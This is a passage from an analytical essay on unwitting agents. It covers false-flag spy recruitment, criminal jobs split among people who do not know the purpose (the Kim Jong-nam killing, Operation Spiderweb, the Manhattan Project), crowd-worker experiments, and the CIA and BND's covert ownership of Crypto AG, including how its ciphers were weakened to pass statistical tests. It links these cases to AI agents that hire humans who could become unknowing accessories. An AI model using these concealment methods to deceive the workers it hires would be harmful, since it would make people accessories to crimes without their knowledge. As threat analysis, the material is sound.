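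A peace researcher has no obvious use for an embassy's secret papers month after month, so by the KGB's standards the requests fitted the false flag badly. But Kliem never asked what the man did with the documents. She wanted to help him with his work and cared little about the foundation.

This seems to have been common. The CIA says that, more often than not, the women came to suspect that their lovers worked for the other side. Many left when they were asked to spy, and others agreed. A few Romeos told the truth fairly early and still received documents for years. The false flag protected the man for the first months, and after that the women kept cooperating out of affection. This made the agent very dependent on one officer, though. When a Romeo had to flee, the service sometimes sent a replacement, but women in love with the first man typically refused the second.

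The disguises also failed in ways their makers had not foreseen. West German counterintelligence learned to look for men with short, tidy haircuts at a time when young men in the West wore their hair long. It followed these men and arrested the Romeos among them as soon as they made a mistake. West Germany prosecuted forty women over four decades.

### The baron at Innsbruck station

Yuri Drozdov, a KGB general who ran officers living abroad under false identities, claimed a greater success. His story became public in a 1995 article in the German magazine *Focus*, which Espionage History Archive's *Operation Scorpion* (2015) translates. The KGB had lost Heinz Felfe, its best agent inside the BND, and wanted a new one. It knew that the BND had taken in many of Hitler's former intelligence officers and that some BND staff still dreamed of a Greater Germany, so Drozdov invented an organization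 for them.

In 1970 a man calling himself Hans Puschke met Heidrun Hofer, a BND secretary and the daughter of an army captain. He told her that in South America he had joined a group of former German officers who planned to found a right-wing conservative organization at home. He said information from BND headquarters would help them. She gave him secret material, including West German crisis plans and missile positions.

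Two years later, Drozdov said, the supposed officers' club recruited a more important agent, a BND man of about 35 whose father was a senior officer. The KGB code-named the recruit D-104. Drozdov, who had taken acting classes, met him at the Innsbruck railway station, posing as Baron von Höhenstein, newly back from exile in South America. They went to a KGB safe house to settle how the recruit would pass on his material. As they parted, the baron sent greetings to the young man's father and said he hoped he would stay loyal to his oath to the Führer.

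A defector's information led West German investigators to Hofer in December 1976. During questioning she jumped from a sixth-floor window and was severely injured, and no trial followed. The BND thought she had worked for the Stasi, so the investigators were also wrong about whom she served. The KGB disbanded the club and told D-104 to keep quiet. According to Drozdov, D-104 had by then long known whom he was really working for.

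The evidence is stronger for Hofer than for D-104. Hofer existed, and the BND's president publicly welcomed her exposure. The translation gives two dates for her arrest, 1967 and 1976, but the first must be a slip because Puschke didn't meet her until 1970. The only evidence for D-104 is Drozdov's word. Drozdov refused to say which department the man worked in, and the BND began looking for the man only when *Focus* asked about him.

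Drozdov also had reasons to invent or embellish the spy. A former CIA specialist who knew Drozdov as an opponent suggested to *Focus* that old KGB men were taking revenge on the BND, or wanted to destroy somebody in it. An invented spy would serve either aim just as well. The story is more credible because Drozdov first told it in a book meant for KGB colleagues, some of whom would have known if it was false. But he then confirmed it to a German magazine, which is odd if he wanted to protect a valued source.

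His account of Hofer is particularly convenient because it makes the loss of an agent part of the plan. He said the net around her had only one purpose, to protect D-104. But she had been supplying military secrets for years and, according to the same article, told the KGB whom it could draw into the club. It is safer to treat the approach to Hofer as a real false-flag recruitment and D-104 as an unconfirmed claim.

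### Shorter deceptions

Some services need the false flag for only a few weeks. In September 2009 an undercover FBI employee phoned Stewart Nozette, an American scientist who had held high security clearances, and claimed to work for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Nozette had been a paid consultant to an Israeli state-owned aerospace company for years. He left classified information in a post office box in return for cash, and the FBI arrested him in October. Because he pleaded guilty to attempted espionage in 2011, no jury had to consider the objection that had worried MI5. He received a 13-year sentence.

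Posing as a private employer can be enough to recruit someone who would refuse to work for any intelligence service. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student who worked for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a sham consultancy in 2018. According to American court papers, he received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He paid some Americans to write reports, supposedly for clients elsewhere in Asia. His own recruiters had first told him they worked for Chinese think tanks. Yeo pleaded guilty in Washington in July 2020.

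The method is still in use. In 2025 researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, traced a group of apparent consulting and recruitment firms with Chinese links that were looking for recently dismissed American officials. That November MI5 warned members of the British parliament that two supposed headhunters on LinkedIn were acting for Chinese intelligence. People who recruit saboteurs through the messaging app Telegram, often for a single job, also use false pretexts.

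Using a real service's flag can also harm that service. In 2012 the journalist Mark Perry reported in *Foreign Policy* that Mossad officers had posed as CIA officers, with American passports and dollars, to recruit members of Jundallah, a militant group that carried out attacks in Iran. Perry relied on unnamed officials who described internal CIA memos, and an Israeli official denied the story. If the story is true, recruits questioned by Iran would have sincerely said they worked for the United States.

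### How rare is the rare bird?

These cases seem at first to contradict Begoum, who called the unwitting double agent "an extremely rare bird". Several of the deceptions lasted for years.

| Agent | Supposed principal | Real principal | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perigoe and Kohout | Gestapo | MI5 | 1942 to at least 1946 | They apparently never learned the truth |
| Kliem | Peace foundation | Stasi | 7 or 12 years | A defector betrayed her |
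| Hofer | German officers' club | KGB | About 6 years | A defector's lead exposed her |
| D-104, if he existed | German officers' club | KGB | Less than 5 years | He learned the truth and stayed |
| Baumgarten | West German BND | KGB | Unknown | The KGB told him |
| Nozette | Mossad | FBI | Less than 2 months | The FBI arrested him |

But Begoum defined a double agent as someone who does secret work for two intelligence services, and nobody in the table fits. The Gestapo had never heard of Perigoe. The BND did not know that Baumgarten had agreed to work for it. Hofer was a BND employee, and Begoum classed people who spy from inside a service's staff as penetrations.

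Perigoe comes closest, because she believed she was helping Germany while she was damaging it. MI5 could deceive her because it only had to imitate the Gestapo. A real German handler would have questioned her, set her tasks and compared her reports with those of other agents, and MI5 would have had to steer her answers without her noticing. The German spies MI5 turned during the war did have real handlers, but they knew that MI5 controlled them. So the cases don't contradict Begoum's judgement, and they show that deceiving an agent about the principal is much easier when the supposed principal has no contact with the agent.

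In all of the longest deceptions, recruits had no way to check the story with the supposed sponsor. Perigoe couldn't telephone Berlin in the middle of a war. The officers' club existed only inside the KGB, and Dietzel's foundation had no one who would contradict him. The BND, by contrast, was real and took an interest in Baumgarten, and Safo avoided exposure only because he happened to be the person the BND asked.

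The recruits also helped sustain the deception. Perigoe wanted to serve the Gestapo, and Kliem did not want to know the truth. These cases are not a random sample, because historians know about the deceptions that a defector or an archive exposed and a few that KGB officers chose to describe. Targets who quickly saw through the false flag and walked away have left almost no trace.

Even in the best case the recruiter depended on luck. Kohout had already thought of taking his secrets to a neutral embassy. If he had gone there to ask about Jack King, he could have learned from Berlin that King was not a German agent.

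## Hiding the purpose of a task from the person who does it

Jack King's recruits knew that they were spying. A principal can also hide the spying or sabotage itself, so that the agent thinks the job is an ordinary one. Such an agent has much less reason to check anything. Kohout might have asked an embassy about Jack King, but a lorry driver wouldn't normally investigate whether his customer really sells wooden cabins.

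The usual method is to split the job into tasks that look ordinary on their own. One person rents a warehouse, another books the freight, and a driver takes the load a thousand miles. None of them would see that anything is wrong without knowing about several of the tasks or looking inside the cargo.

Some tasks reveal more of the purpose than others. The person who rents the warehouse may never learn what happened to the goods, but the person who delivers them to the target, or touches the victim, is there at the end and sees the most. For that task, the principal can either find someone willing to do it knowingly or give a false explanation that holds up until the act is over.

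### The prank in Kuala Lumpur

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX, a nerve agent, on Kim Jong-nam's face in a terminal at Kuala Lumpur's airport. He died on the way to hospital. Airport cameras had filmed the attack, and within three days the police arrested Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, back at the same terminal, and Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, at a hotel. The North Korean men the police suspected of directing them had flown out on the day of the killing.

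Both women said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a hidden-camera show. Their lawyers said the men had approached them separately and had already paid them to play similar pranks on strangers in public, using harmless liquids. If so, the rehearsals taught the women what to do and also gave them good reason to believe that the final job, which differed only in the liquid, was harmless.

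The prosecution charged both women with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence. In August 2018 the judge, Azmi Ariffin, refused to acquit them at the halfway stage, ruling only that they had a case to answer. The Independent reported that he doubted the prank explanation because there was no hidden television crew and nobody tried to let the target in on the joke. According to The Irish Times' *Women accused of Kim Jong Nam murder to defend charges*, he accepted that the women shared an intention to kill with four people still at large, but found too little evidence to call the killing a political assassination.

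The judge's doubts concerned things the women could have noticed themselves. But someone used to online pranks filmed on a phone might not expect a crew, or expect to see a hidden camera. Security cameras showed the women hurrying to the toilets afterwards to wash their hands. Prosecutors took this as a sign that they knew about the poison, while the defence replied that anyone with oily hands would do the same. Doan's return to the airport two days later fits her story better than the prosecution's, since a knowing killer would probably have stayed away.

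No court settled the question, because both cases ended before either woman testified. In March 2019, after lobbying by Indonesia, prosecutors withdrew the charge against Siti Aisyah without giving a reason. They first refused to do the same for Doan, then accepted her guilty plea to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means. She left prison that May.

If the women told the truth, English-derived criminal law would call them "innocent agents." An innocent agent carries out the physical act of a crime without guilty knowledge, and the law treats the person who arranged it as the one who committed it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the principle to people hired by AI agents, whose liability would probably depend on what they knew. An innocent agent may still be held in custody and have to persuade a court that she knew nothing.

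### Freight for a bridge and some airfields

On 8 October 2022 a lorry exploded on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. The blast killed the driver and four people in a car, Karpova (2026) reported for Russian state television in *Апелляция утвердила пожизненный приговор обвиняемым в теракте на Крымском мосту*. According to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, the explosives had travelled from Odesa through Bulgaria, Georgia and Armenia inside rolls of plastic film, and the consignment papers changed on the way. Many people had therefore handled what looked like an ordinary load of building material.

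In November 2025 a Russian military court sentenced eight men to life imprisonment for the attack. All of them said they had not known about the explosives. Oleg Antipov, who ran a freight company in St Petersburg, went to the FSB after the explosion, according to his family. In 2023 Vasyl Maliuk, then head of the SBU, the Ukrainian security service behind the bombing, said publicly that the service had kept the plan from many of the people it used. An appeal court upheld the sentences in September 2026, and Mamonova (2026), in *Осужденные за теракт на Крымском мосту обжалуют приговор в Верховном суде России*, reported that all eight planned to appeal to the Supreme Court.

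Maliuk had an obvious reason to protect anyone who had knowingly helped him, so his word doesn't prove the eight innocent. The verdict is also weak evidence of their guilt, because Russian military courts very rarely acquit anyone of terrorism.

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, drones rose from lorries parked near four Russian military airfields and attacked the aircraft there. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while NATO estimated that 10 to 13 were completely destroyed. The SBU's agents in Chelyabinsk, Artem Timofeyev and his wife, knew the purpose. They had assembled the drones and hidden them in the roofs of wooden cabins. The roofs opened by remote control and distant pilots flew the drones, so nobody in Russia had to carry out the attack, and the five drivers only had to park in the right places.

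Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025) reconstructs how two of them ended up there. Mikhail Ryumin and Vasily Pytikov heard about the job from someone at a truck stop. For two months they repaired used lorries for Timofeyev, who paid them 50,000 roubles a month, about $600. Ryumin's wife saw the cabin and the travel documents, and neither made her suspicious. A friend of Pytikov's had carried similar cabins around the country for almost eight years. He said that those cabins came sealed, that a driver wouldn't start taking the walls apart, and that he would have taken this load too.

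Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, retelling a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that one driver noticed a roof had shifted, found the drones and telephoned Timofeyev in shock. Timofeyev, with help from Maliuk, told him that the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were there to monitor wildlife. The explosives were not visible, and the driver accepted the explanation and even repaired the roof. In Maliuk's version, which United24 Media quotes, an undercover associate had set off the roof mechanism by accident, and the SBU supported its story with a bonus. In both versions, the SBU had to invent an explanation quickly, and the operation depended on a driver believing it.

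The drivers were also hard to hurry, because Maliuk could hardly tell them why the date was important. He complained that they disappeared around the May holidays and delayed him by almost a month.

Ignorance was more dangerous for Pytikov, whose lorry broke down in the Russian Far East and caught fire on the day of the attack. A driver who knew about the cargo would have run from the fire, but video shows a man entering the trailer with something red in his hand just before an explosion. Pytikov's friend recognized the man as Pytikov and wonders whether he was carrying a fire extinguisher.

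Ryumin was dozing in his cab when drones began flying out of his trailer. He phoned his wife, who told him to call the police. The drivers say they did call the police and tried to bring the drones down. Russian authorities arrested the four survivors and charged them with terrorism.

The four truck drivers spent more than a year in custody. Then a deputy prosecutor general refused to approve the indictment because investigators had found no direct evidence of guilt and too little circumstantial evidence, according to Meduza's *Moscow court frees four truck drivers unwittingly used by Ukraine* (2026). A Moscow court released the men on 16 September 2026, but Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reports that the case has gone back to investigators, and that the men must stay in Moscow and may not use the internet or speak to one another.

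The known facts don't support very well the idea that the outcomes differed because of what the men in each case knew. Drivers in the drone case and a freight broker in the bridge case reportedly went to the authorities themselves, and Ukraine described people in both cases as unaware. The drivers could more credibly claim surprise, because they were still with their lorries when the drones came out. The bridge defendants had handled papers and cargo days or weeks earlier, so nobody could see how they reacted when they found out.

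In Malaysia and in Operation Spiderweb, the people who knew the purpose got away, leaving behind those who apparently didn't. The Spiderweb drivers' ignorance kept the attack secret beforehand, but it could not hide that Artem Timofeyev had paid them, so the Timofeyevs needed to leave. They crossed into Kazakhstan four days before the attack, and the day after it the authorities in Irkutsk region published a wanted notice for him.

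### A hundred thousand people and the bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, withheld its purpose from far more people, though they at least knew their principal, since they worked for the US government or its contractors during a war. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and, because turnover was high, roughly half a million over the whole war. In August 1945 *Life* magazine guessed that a few dozen men had understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand others knew the work involved atoms. A thousand seems too low, given the size of the scientific staff at Los Alamos alone, but the great majority of workers certainly didn't know.

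General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, recalled in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that he made strict compartmentalization the rule. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, many of them just out of school, watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in range, without knowing that they were separating uranium isotopes. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge of the district, recalled that they outproduced a team of scientists in a contest, because the scientists kept stopping to find out why a needle had moved. An operator needed only the dial readings to do this job, so not knowing what they measured did little harm to her work.

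Other tasks suffered when the people doing them didn't know their purpose. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them what the work was for, they completed nine in three months and invented better methods. Practice and better organization may explain part of the improvement, but Feynman credited it mostly to their knowing the purpose.

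Feynman also said that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solution without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction, or that water made this more likely. The Army had not wanted them to know how much material a bomb needed. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger and refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff learned the facts.

Workers could see that they were part of something huge and secret, and they guessed at its purpose. At Hanford in Washington State, where DuPont made plutonium, people joked that the plant was making nylon stockings or campaign buttons for Roosevelt's fourth term. Around Los Alamos, there were rumours that the laboratory was working on submarines or poison gas. Oppenheimer sent staff into the bars of Santa Fe to spread the story that it was building an electric rocket, but hardly anybody took an interest.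 The real purpose was easier to hide than most secrets because few people would have thought of it.

The Army's official history, Vincent Jones's *Manhattan* (1985), records more than 1,500 investigations into leaks of project information, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. In 1944, agents questioned the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction* after he printed a story about a uranium bomb. The author and editor had worked from published physics.

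All this effort missed the most damaging spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were physicists at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists there discuss the whole problem freely, so both men were close to the finished weapon and understood it. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, a safety job that took him into buildings other workers could not enter. The public learned about him only in 2007.

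David Greenglass, the Los Alamos machinist, is an even better example of the limits of compartmentalization. The Army had kept the purpose of his work from him. He testified that he first learned he was working on an atomic bomb from his wife, who had heard it from Julius Rosenberg, a member of the Soviet spy network.

The project's secrecy therefore worked well against gossip but much less well against people who already knew the purpose or were trying to find it out. It also depended on fences, censored mail and a patriotic workforce that mostly agreed not to ask questions, none of which an intelligence service has when it hires strangers in a hostile country.

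### Paying strangers five cents

Court cases can't show how many people would have turned down a suspicious job. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014), in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, tried to measure this with 1,140 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They posted pairs of tasks under different employers' names, and each task paid five cents. The "attack task" sent workers to the "target task", which asked them to type the text in an image. The researchers told some workers to copy that text back to the first employer and others to type a particular answer. They ran both tasks themselves, so nobody was harmed.

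| What the attack task asked for | Share who complied |
|---|---|
| Do the target task and report back | 73.8% |
| Copy the details of an obviously fake credit card | 62.1% |
| Copy the details of a real-looking credit card | 32.8% |
| Type "sun" for a scrawl that might be "sun", "fun" or "gun" | 75.0% |

The differences between the first, second and fourth rows were not statistically significant. In the table, compliance fell sharply only when the card looked real. It also fell when the attack task told workers to type "sun" for a word that clearly read "length". Of the workers who saw that word, 28% typed "sun" and the rest gave the right answer.

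The scrawl is the closest match to a well-split task. Workers without instructions most often read it as "gun", but with instructions the most common answer was "sun". The instructed workers changed another employer's results and had no particular reason to think they were doing anything wrong.

The credit card result is harder to interpret because, as Lasecki and colleagues acknowledged, they could not tell why workers took part or refused. The third who complied must have included people who didn't notice the problem, people who noticed and didn't care, and perhaps some who assumed it was a test. Some workers contacted the researchers about the attack task, and a real attacker would have to worry most about people like them.

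In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015), the same researchers again found that about a third of workers would hand over possibly sensitive information, and that higher pay doubled the share. More people also complied for higher pay in an earlier experiment by Nicolas Christin and colleagues, whose abstract the security writer Bruce Schneier posted in *Paying People to Infect their Computers*. Christin's team asked people to download and run a program without saying what it did. Of those who saw the task, 22% ran the program for one cent and 43% for a dollar.

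In a later study with a benign purpose, *CrowdMask* (2017), Kaur, Gordon and colleagues cut photographs into pieces so that workers could find private material in them without learning whose it was. Seven out of ten workers still recognized a credit card from a tenth of it, choosing from five possible answers. Only four in ten recognized a face from a tenth of it.

Recognizing whose face it was was much harder. Workers who had seen a whole face picked the same person out of a line-up of six about 60% of the time. When the face was cut into three segments, the rate fell to 13%, which is no better than guessing. The samples were small, with ten workers for each size of card fragment, but the gap is large. Splitting a task seems to hide its specifics much better than its general nature. A driver might likewise work out that he is carrying something illegal without knowing that it is a bomb.

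Nobody in these experiments risked prison, and the tasks took minutes, so the results are better evidence about the first job a stranger accepts online than about later ones. They still matter for AI agents that post tasks for people, since *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) warns that workers on one such marketplace may become unknowing accessories to fraud.

### How suspicion builds up

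A worker who takes several jobs from the same employer gets several chances to notice something. An invented example shows how quickly they can add up. Suppose the odds that a job is criminal are 1 to 10,000 before the worker has noticed anything odd. Suppose also that each clue, such as a false name on a delivery note, is 50 times likelier if the job is criminal, and that the clues are independent. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by 50 for every clue:

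odds after k clues = (1/10,000) × 50ᵏ

Odds convert to a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves.

| Clues noticed | Odds that the job is criminal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 93% |
| 4 | 625 | 99.8% |

A sensible person who sees one clue should still conclude that the employer is almost certainly honest, which is why a single odd job can go unreported. If they see two more clues of the same strength, crime becomes the obvious explanation.

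The same arithmetic explains why splitting a job among workers helps hide its purpose. If three workers notice one clue each and don't compare notes, each should put the chance at 0.5%. If one worker does all three tasks, or the three share their clues, the estimate should be 93%. Giving the same person repeated tasks therefore makes them more likely to suspect the purpose. A principal who wants to avoid that has to keep finding new people, any of whom might call the police.

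Harmless jobs make a criminal employer seem less likely, as the rehearsals in Kuala Lumpur may have done, but usually not by much. If an uneventful job is 0.9 times as likely with a criminal employer as with an honest one, ten of them would lower the probability that the employer is criminal only from 93%, the figure after three clues, to 81%.

A good excuse has a larger effect. If a cover story makes one of the three clues only twice as likely under a criminal employer as under an honest one, instead of 50 times as likely, the chance that the employer is criminal falls to 33%. Real clues are also rarely independent. An employer who dodges tax may both pay in cash and skip the paperwork, and a worker who settles on that explanation will discount the next oddity too.

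People also don't update their beliefs this neatly, especially when they need the money. The driver who found the drones had a strong clue but accepted a story about wildlife. The bonus might have been another clue, since haulage firms don't normally pay drivers extra for accepting an explanation.

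## Companies and foundations secretly run by intelligence services

A principal that owns a real company rarely has to invent a cover story at short notice. The staff get a monthly salary and take odd instructions from a manager they know, and customers pay for goods that mostly work. Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines, operated this way. The CIA owned half of the company, and later the whole, for a total of about 48 years. Dickson Yeo's sham consultancy had no such staff, customers or goods, and only had to look convincing while he collected CVs.

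Outsiders know the story mainly from two secret histories: a 96-page CIA account finished in 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained both, and Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints Greg Miller's February 2020 investigation for the *Post*. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, later obtained the CIA history too. In its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee accepts the document as genuine but notes mistakes about Switzerland. Both histories come from the services that ran the operation, so their claims of success need some caution.

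### The understanding with Boris Hagelin

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in large numbers. In the early 1950s he moved his business to Switzerland and developed a better machine, the CX-52. American codebreakers feared losing access to much of the world's traffic if he sold it freely.

One of them, William Friedman, had been Hagelin's friend since the 1930s. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, the two men agreed that Hagelin would sell his best models only to countries the United States approved. Other countries would get older, weaker ones, and the Americans would pay him up to $700,000 for the lost sales. Nobody put this in writing, and the American agencies quarrelled for years over whether to pay.

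According to the Daily Herald account, Hagelin kept his side of the bargain from the start. But Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a detailed history by two Dutch specialists who advised the journalists, reports that in 1957, as unsold CX-52s piled up, he secretly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the forbidden list. The intelligence services did not fully control even a friendly owner with a financial stake in the arrangement.

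In 1960 the CIA turned its handshake agreement with Hagelin into a written licensing agreement with regular payments. It later paid him to pursue unprofitable customers whose messages the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, wanted to read. The agencies also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different ideas of how to use the machines safely.

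Until the mid-1960s, the Americans had mostly kept secure machines away from buyers. Then electronics replaced gears, and Crypto AG's engineers needed help because they had little experience with circuits. The NSA designed the cipher for the company's first electronic model, the H-460, so that the agency could read customers' messages.

### A company without a visible owner

By the end of the 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80 and wanted to sell Crypto AG. French and West German intelligence proposed to buy the company together, and the Germans then invited the Americans to join. The CIA agreed on condition that the French stayed out. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million and split the cost. Crypto Museum puts the price at 25 million Swiss francs and converts this to about $7 million. At the exchange rate of the time, about 4.3 francs to the dollar, 25 million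 francs was about $5.8 million, so the accounts probably describe the same payment.

The buyers used an arrangement that Hagelin had set up years earlier to save tax. Crypto AG belonged to a holding company in Liechtenstein, and the local law firm Marxer and Goop could decline to answer questions about it because lawyers don't discuss their clients. Ownership took the form of bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the share certificates. No register lists the holder's name, so a sale leaves no public trace.

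A West German trust company bought the holding company on behalf of the federal property administration, which passed the papers to the BND. The BND then gave half of the shares to the CIA. As in a chain of cutouts, each participant dealt only with the next one and had a plausible but wrong idea of who the owner was.

| Who | Who they thought owned Crypto AG |
|---|---|
| The Liechtenstein law firm | The German trust company |
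| The German trust company | The federal property administration |
| The head of Motorola, which helped to build the machines | Siemens, with the CIA and NSA supplying designs |
| Most employees | Nobody told them, and Siemens was ready to pose as the owner |
| The chief executives | The CIA and the BND |

The law firm may have guessed more than this. According to the BND history, the firm's annual fee was "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance".

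Sture Nyberg was the only member of the new board who knew about the CIA's role. Because he also ran the company from day to day, no one else on the board needed to know. The two services made decisions in their own meetings, and Nyberg presented them as company policy. Dobson (2020), in *Operation Rubicon*, also counts Hagelin's son Bo among the first people who knew. The journalists and Crypto Museum say the Americans hid the deal from Bo because they thought him unpredictable. Their version seems likelier, since Dobson also describes how anxious the services were to keep the company out of Bo's hands.

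### How a cipher can look random and still repeat

An electronic cipher machine turns a message into ones and zeros and adds a second stream of ones and zeros, called the key stream. It adds without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. The receiver's machine, set the same way, produces the same key stream and adds it again, which restores the message. Nobody could break the cipher if the key stream were truly random and the sender never reused any of it, but a machine can only imitate randomness.

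Crypto AG's machines did this with shift registers. A register is a row of cells, each of which holds a one or a zero. At every step the whole row moves one place to the left. The bit that drops out at the left end joins the key stream, and the machine fills the empty cell on the right with the sum of certain cells. Here is a toy register with four cells that starts at 1000:

| The new bit is the sum of | Key stream before it repeats | Length |
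|---|---|---|
| the first and second cells | 100010011010111 | 15 bits |
| the first and third cells | 100010 | 6 bits |

Moving one connection shortens the cycle by more than half, and a buyer who sees only the outside of the box can't tell which version he has.

A register with n cells can produce at most 2ⁿ − 1 bits before it repeats. With 16 cells, that is 65,535 bits, or 13,107 characters in the five-bit code that teleprinters used. A customer who tested 5,000 characters of output would find no repetition. But if an embassy sent 20,000 characters on one setting, it would encipher the last 6,893 with key it had already used.

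This is a serious mistake, because anyone who adds the two stretches of enciphered text together removes the key:

(message A + key) + (message B + key) = message A + message B

The codebreaker now has two messages mixed together. He guesses a phrase in one of them, such as an ambassador's full title, and subtracts it. If the guess is right, readable words from the other message appear.

Real machines combined registers in more complicated ways, which made them harder to break but gave a designer more places to hide a flaw. Peter Jenks of the NSA realized that a clever mathematician could design a circuit that seemed to produce endless random characters but repeated soon enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern.

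A cipher machine with a long cycle could also be weak. Jenks first tried his ideas on the mechanical CX-52, lengthening its cycle but making the movement of its wheels predictable to the NSA. Crypto AG advertised this as the more secure version, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

According to the BND history, the services eventually required the flaw in a rigged cipher to escape the usual statistical tests. If somebody found it anyway, it had to be easy to pass off as a programming or human error.

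### Engineers who did their jobs too well

Crypto AG's engineers received the rigged designs through respectable companies. West German codebreakers sent their designs through Siemens, which had a contract to advise Crypto AG in return for 5% of its sales. The NSA sent its designs through Motorola or through Intercom Associates, a CIA cover company that posed as a consultancy. A small manufacturer might well buy advice from bigger firms, so the engineers had an ordinary explanation for the designs' origin. But it didn't explain why the flaws were so easy to spot, or why managers wouldn't let anyone correct them.

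Peter Frutiger, the head of research, corrected weaknesses in the company's ciphers. When the Syrian army found a weakness in its voice encryption, he replaced the cipher with a good one, and the NSA could no longer read the traffic. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him in March 1977. The firing angered the CIA, which would rather have kept Frutiger quiet on the payroll. Frutiger gave a different account in 2020, saying that he had known everything, had cooperated with the Americans and had left for reasons of conscience. His repairs are hard to reconcile with full cooperation, unless he changed his mind at some point.

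In 1978 Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, a gifted electrical engineer. The NSA warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Jürg Spörndli, were soon testing the company's products, and they became convinced they could break one with just 100 characters of a message in both plain and enciphered form.

An attacker who has both the plain and encrypted forms of a message can subtract one from the other to get the key stream. With a single simple register of 16 cells, 32 consecutive bits of key are enough to work out the connections and predict the rest of the key. The company's machines were more complex, but 100 characters was still very weak security for a government.

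Caflisch then designed a cipher so strong that the NSA feared it couldn't break it. Fifty machines had come off the production line before managers noticed. They sold those fifty to banks and put the rigged cipher back into the rest.

Both engineers were doing the work the company had hired them to do and meant the CIA no harm, but whenever they succeeded, the NSA stood to lose a source. This is a particular problem with unwitting experts. Unlike a lorry driver, who helps the operation by delivering the load, a cryptographer who does her job well removes the flaw the operation depends on.

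Wagner eventually told a few of the researchers, truthfully, that Crypto AG "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the West German government was restricting the company's technology. That explanation was only partly wrong, and it seems to have calmed them.

By then the services had concluded that they couldn't steer a research department from a distance and needed someone inside who knew the secret. Their first choice, who came from Siemens, could not cope with the deception. He began to drink and lost his job after a traffic accident. His successor, also from Siemens, did little better.

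In 1979 Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, was invited to Munich for what he thought was a job interview. At the lunch break two men asked him to stay behind. One of them, a BND officer, asked whether he now understood who really owned Crypto AG, and Widman immediately agreed to join.

He became the company's scientific adviser and met the codebreakers every six weeks to agree on new designs. The engineers found it much harder to argue with him than with an anonymous consultant, because he was a respected academic who could explain his choices. The CIA history calls him the "irreplaceable man". If he was, keeping the secret now depended on someone who could have exposed all of it.

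### How the company answered its customers

Customers found weaknesses too. Crypto Museum describes a series of complaints that followed much the same course.

| Year | Complaint | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Italy and Egypt found the H-460's cipher weak | A new cipher for each customer, which the NSA could still read with more computing power |
| 1978 | Egypt complained about a teleprinter cipher | The NSA's repair, in place of a stronger one by Spörndli |
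| 1979 | Argentina's navy found a flaw in the newest machines | The NSA's repair |
| 1982 | Argentina suspected that Britain had read its messages in the Falklands War | Widman blamed an outdated voice scrambler |

A complaint was therefore a chance to sell or install something new. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring write in *Operation Rubicon* that the replacements were no more secure but usually reassured the customer.

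Widman's answer in 1982 worked because part of it was true. The voice scramblers were insecure, so the Argentines could accept that they had lost secrets while still believing that their main cipher machines were unbreakable, and they kept buying. Their reaction to the flaw three years earlier had been more self-interested. They had wanted help reading their neighbours' messages and a promise that Crypto AG wouldn't warn the neighbours.

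### Hans Bühler's nine months in Iran

Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, on a trip to Tehran in March 1992 and held him for nine months. He did not know about the CIA's and BND's involvement in the company or the flaws in the machines he sold, so he could not reveal them to his captors.

The sources disagree about why Iran arrested him. According to the Daily Herald, Iran was acting on suspicions dating from 1986, when President Reagan all but announced that the United States was reading Libyan messages. Iran knew that Libya used the same brand of machine. Crypto Museum reports that the charges never mentioned rigged equipment, and that the CIA later thought Iran had wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian held in Switzerland. Iran started buying from Crypto AG again almost immediately, which fits the second explanation better.

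Iran asked for $1 million in bail. The company didn't have the money and the White House refused to let the CIA pay, so the BND secretly paid the full amount. Bühler came home in January 1993, traumatized and convinced that Iran knew more about his employer than he did. He began talking to journalists despite a non-disclosure agreement. The company fired him that March against the wishes of its secret owners, who had learned from Frutiger's case that employees were harder to manage after being fired than while unhappy in their jobs. Bühler then found Frutiger, and in 1994 both appeared in a report on Swiss television.

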